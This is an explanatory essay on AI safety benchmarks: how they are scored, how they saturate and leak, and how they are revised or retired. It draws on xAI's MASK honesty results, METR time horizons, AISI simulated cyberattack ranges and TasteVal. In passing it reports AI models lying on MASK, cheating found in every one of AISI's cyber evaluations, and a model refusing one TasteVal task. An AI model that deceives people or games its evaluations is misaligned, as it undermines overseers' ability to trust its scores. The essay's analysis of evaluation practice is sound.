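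A good argument for the new rule is that an actor who claims to be a zookeeper is not lying, and MASK itself tried to exclude obvious role-play. But many of the benchmark's situations give the model a role in which it writes something, such as a press statement, that could deceive a reader who doesn't know the model is acting. How much Grok's score should fall depends on where the grader draws the line between role-play and lying, and the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 describe the rule in only one sentence.

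xAI could have made the change easier to interpret by running old and new models on both versions. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall from 49% to 0.67% reflects greater honesty. The old limit would also mean little on the new scale, because Grok 4.6's rate could rise 26-fold and still be under 50%. A developer that changes a test therefore has to justify a new limit as well.

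### Fixed numbers or overall judgment

xAI's numerical limit was poorly chosen, but it did make one failure visible. Anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and ask why the company had released the model. A number set in advance also makes it harder to lower the standard once a product is ready and a delay would be expensive.

According to the Grok 4.6 card, the model is below the June 2026 framework's safety thresholds for hazardous knowledge, but the published framework contains no such thresholds. The model scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the 22.1% average of expert virologists. xAI may have good reasons for considering that acceptable, but outsiders can't tell what score would have been too high.

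Judgment has advantages over a fixed limit, however. The people deciding can discount a score if the model recognised the test, or act on a warning that no benchmark covers. They can also respond when a published limit becomes obsolete. Most of xAI's February 2025 examples would soon have become obsolete if the company had applied them to models without safeguards. A fixed limit also gives developers a reason to train for the test, which makes the score a less reliable measure of danger.

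Most developers whose policies METR compared rely less on benchmark numbers than xAI did in 2025. OpenAI's threshold for biology, for example, is whether a model gives novices meaningful help, which is closer to the actual harm than any multiple-choice score. But two teams could interpret "meaningful" differently, and the developer usually decides whether a model has reached the threshold. Outside assessments of these policies have found that developers say little about how much risk they would tolerate, and that some commitments weakened between versions without a clear justification. When a developer doesn't explain a change, outsiders can't tell whether it was made to fix a bad rule or because the rule was inconvenient.

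A developer can combine the two approaches, using both a published limit and human judgment. Crossing the limit would stop the release automatically. A named person who did not manage the product could lift the stop, but only by publishing the score, the limit and the reasons. The same person could also use other evidence to block a model that stayed under the limit, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update.

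Under such a rule, xAI might still have released Grok Code Fast 1 on the same grounds, that people would use it mainly for programming. But it would have had to admit that the model exceeded the limit and explain why a limit on dishonesty mattered less for an agent that writes and runs code. Readers could then have judged whether the exception was sound or the limit had been wrong.

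## Revising or retiring a benchmark that models have outgrown

The health ministry's rule requires a model to query at least 80% of the conflicting requests in the hospital's benchmark. Suppose that two years later every supplier's model queries at least 59 of the 60. The models may have become careful, or they may have been trained on the items, and the ministry can't tell which from the scores alone.

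| Sign that a benchmark is wearing out | How to confirm it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The best models score near the maximum | Check that the remaining failures come from the models and not from faulty items | Write harder items, or keep the test only as a minimum standard |
| Items or answers have leaked | Compare scores on old items with scores on new ones of similar difficulty | Replace the items and hide the new ones |
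| People now mean something else by the concept | Compare the scoring rule with the claims people make from the score | Publish a numbered new version and run several models on both |
| Nobody can supply a reference | Count the items that no qualified person has completed or can check | Use a different reference, narrow the claim, or withdraw the test |

### New items and hidden items

New items can help a benchmark distinguish between models again. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores on ExploitBench, a computer-security benchmark, of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On a version labelled June–August 2026, the same models scored 39.0% and 11.5%. The new version leaves room to measure improvement in Astra's successors. The drop doesn't show how much leaked answers raised the old scores, because the newer items may be harder.

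Designers can also misjudge what models will find hard. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in one security test, the model solved 30% of the challenges labelled "Medium", 39% of those labelled "Hard", and none of those labelled "Elite". Replacing the medium challenges with hard ones might have made that test slightly easier for this model.

Hiding a benchmark's test items slows leakage. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, tests models on data their developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it begins with models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST plans four phases, and the first admits only a few outside models and tasks. NIST warns users not to assume that scores on so few datasets predict performance in all real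 applications, and a published result doesn't mean the government endorses a product.

Even a hidden test can become less reliable if developers use it repeatedly. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a test of 200 hidden items, and each version has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is 3.2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 76% on average, even though no version is better than another. In practice, versions of one model tend to fail the same items, so the effect would be smaller. Organisers can reduce it further by limiting how often each developer may submit.

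### Neglected safety benchmarks

Repairing or replacing a benchmark takes a maintainer, and many safety benchmarks may no longer have an active one. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, and lists 137 (70%) as having stale code repositories and 96 (49%) as having stale datasets on Hugging Face. An old dataset can still be useful, since comparing models over several years requires fixed items. But if nobody maintains it, users who find a wrong answer have nobody to tell, and later users get no warning about leaks.

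The catalogue also shows that the same name can mean different things. One benchmark's "safety score" measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, another's measures safety for particular users, and a third's is a weighted measure of medical safety. The meaning can also change within one benchmark, as when xAI stopped counting obvious role-play as lying on MASK. Solanke recommends that each release define its metrics exactly and that maintenance count as part of a benchmark's quality.

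### How METR estimates a time horizon

A benchmark scored as a percentage has a ceiling of 100%. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* proposed a measure with no fixed maximum, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time.

METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of 2 hours and 8 hours give 4 hours. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's success to task length. A simple version is

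*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. A model with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the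 project, who are slower than someone who already knows the code.

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks differ so much from real work that the time-horizon measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. Witkin cites differences that METR itself lists, including that the tasks involve no other agents and seldom penalise mistakes. METR accepts that models do worse on messier tasks and doesn't claim that a model with an eight-hour horizon could do a day of someone's job.

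In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite with a larger one. METR's announcement (2026) reports that the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. The models were the same, and METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. If a regulation had applied to models with horizons over 3 hours, a 55% rise from 2 hours to 3.1 would have brought a model under it without any change in the model's ability. Because METR published the shifts, a regulator could have noticed this and adjusted the limit.

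The larger suite was soon inadequate for measuring the strongest models. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model passes nearly all the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is outside the range tested, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

### When people can no longer supply the reference

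METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, so their results can no longer show how much better a model could do.

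Much of the remaining gap is in work that software can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To measure progress on tasks like these, experts have to spend time judging every attempt, and they may disagree about what counts as good.

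Long tasks with checkable answers have a different problem, which is the cost of timing people. If a 27-hour horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, after a year it would be

27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours.

One attempt at a 270-hour task would take a person almost seven weeks of full-time work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research skill, priced its experts' time at $119 an hour. At that rate, one attempt would cost about $32,000, and three attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost $1.9 million and take about eight years of working time in total. During the seven weeks of one attempt, the horizon would grow from 270 hours to about 365.

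Some tasks would also have to be much longer than the model's horizon, because evaluators need tasks that the model usually fails. With the simple curve above and *b* = 1, a model succeeds 20% of the time on tasks four times as long as its horizon. Here, each attempt at such a task would take a person 1,080 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Few people would take that on for a benchmark, and those who finished might differ a lot from those who gave up.

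This illustrates the cost of human baselines and is not a forecast. The trend could slow or speed up, and success on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research. In that data, the length of real tasks that models could complete at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

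Evaluators can estimate how long a task would take people instead of timing them, as METR already does for some tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including those for tasks no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

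A replacement benchmark could also compare costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. The project's history contains 82 improvements, so METR didn't have to recruit people to repeat the work. It estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and that the six models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR calls the $2,500 estimate very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates of the effort.

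### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack on a simulated network by themselves. Between April and December 2026, models completed the attack on three of these networks, one after another.

| When in 2026 | Network | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, a company network | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
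| By May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Counting steps showed progress before any model could finish. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the May figures. The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence that the newer version was better at it. If the nine successes were distributed at random across the 20 runs, the newer version would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. Its completion of Cooling Tower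 is better evidence, because no earlier model had completed it.

These two networks lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which had stronger protections and no deliberately planted route to the goal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it on its first attempt.

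The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which supports a true success rate above 78% on this network, at 95% confidence. But the runs are effectively repeated attempts at a single item, so they provide little evidence of how often the model would succeed on other networks.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, so the test doesn't show whether they could have got that far from outside the network. The error can't fully explain their success, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time under the test conditions. AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside it in the next version.

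Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security team monitored it or responded, and one standard protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. But a larger budget, better tools or help from a person might have improved the models' results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

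AISI also reports in its list of publications that raising the limit on computing power changes the capability evaluators measure, and that it found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Evaluators therefore need to state the limit they used and check how a model reached the goal before they count a run as a success.

### Research judgment as a new measurement frontier

Designers can extend the measurement frontier, the edge of what existing tests can score reliably, by making tasks harder or by isolating an ability that older tests mixed with others. *TasteVal* (October 2026) does both for part of research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn define as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Scores on earlier tests that had models carry out research from start to finish also depended on how well the models wrote code.

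*TasteVal* separates the two by dividing the work between two models. The tested model describes experiments and draws conclusions from the reports it receives. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and runs the experiments. Each run can use up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised processor. The eight tasks cover different parts of AI development, such as selecting training data.

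Twenty-four experts provided the human baseline, with at least two on each task. They worked with the same coding model and the same budget, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task. The main score is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed ÷ computing the model needed,

with both measured at the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differed greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight, so its score comes from the other seven.

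Jaffe and Sherburn designed the benchmark to last. They keep the tasks private, and the best possible results are far beyond what the experts achieved. The multiplier could still stop being useful before the tasks do, because once a model passes the expert's final result, the comparison measures only how quickly the model reached that result. The scoring therefore also uses older models as references. If one model were 1.2 times as efficient as the experts and a newer model were twice as efficient as that one, the newer model would score 2.4. This lets the scale continue after models overtake people, although errors in one comparison carry over into the next.

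The choice of measure also affects how fast progress seems to be. The compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023. Someone forecasting AI research would have to decide which measure matters more.

*TasteVal* gives models the problem, so it doesn't test whether they can choose one worth solving. Its tasks also have a clear score to improve, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by half or more, though with so few tasks the drops were not statistically significant. They also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. *TasteVal* therefore leaves much of research taste unmeasured,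 including the part that may matter most for new discoveries.

### When a control depends on a retired benchmark

People can keep using a benchmark long after its maintainers stop recommending it. OpenAI publicly explained why it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, but most benchmarks have no organisation of that size to spread the news. Solanke notes that AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 citations, and a notice in its repository would reach few of the people who cite it. Maintainers should put a withdrawal notice wherever people find the items or the scores, and tell known users directly. For the hospital's benchmark, it might read:

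> The hospital withdraws version 1.1 on 1 March 2028. Its items appeared on a public website in May 2027, and several models can now reproduce them. Scores for models trained before May 2027 remain usable for comparison, but a high score for a later model is not evidence that it detects conflicting facts. Version 2.0 has new, hidden items, and its card lists the results of six older models on both versions. Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable, so any rule based on version 1.1 needs a new limit.

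After this notice, the ministry still has a rule but no working test to enforce it. If it drops the rule, hospitals can use any model. If it keeps accepting version 1.1, it will approve models that have memorised the answers. It should stop accepting new passes and let hospitals keep using their approved models for now, as long as pharmacists check the replies. It should also retest approved models that may have trained on the leaked items.

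The reason for retiring a benchmark affects whether it remains useful. If models had reached 60 out of 60 without any leak, the test could still serve as a minimum standard, because a new model that scored 40 would deserve a closer look.

If the test measured a dangerous ability, the developer should keep the protections that a near-perfect score triggered and apply them to more capable models too, until better evidence shows that they are unnecessary. The developer should be equally cautious if the test's answers leaked. Memorised answers may have made a model look more dangerous than it is, but that doesn't show it is safe.

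The people responsible for the control should base the replacement test on the claim it needs to support. The ministry wants to know whether a model will notice conflicts in its hospitals' requests, so fresh requests from several hospitals would be better than harder puzzles about conflicting weights. The ministry should run several models on both the old and new tests, as METR did, before it sets a limit for the new one.

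Some decisions based on the old test will also need review. Help Net Security reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A control can specify what triggers a review, such as the best model passing 90% of the items or a set number of months elapsing. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow tenfold between annual reviews and by about 80% between quarterly ones.

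When no replacement is ready, the ministry could publish an interim rule that states what evidence is missing, who is responsible for obtaining it and when the rule expires. Until then, it could approve models only for wards where a pharmacist reviews every dose, and collect the pharmacists' corrections as material for the next benchmark. Removing the named benchmark and relying on overall judgment, as xAI did in its June 2026 framework, gives outsiders little to check.
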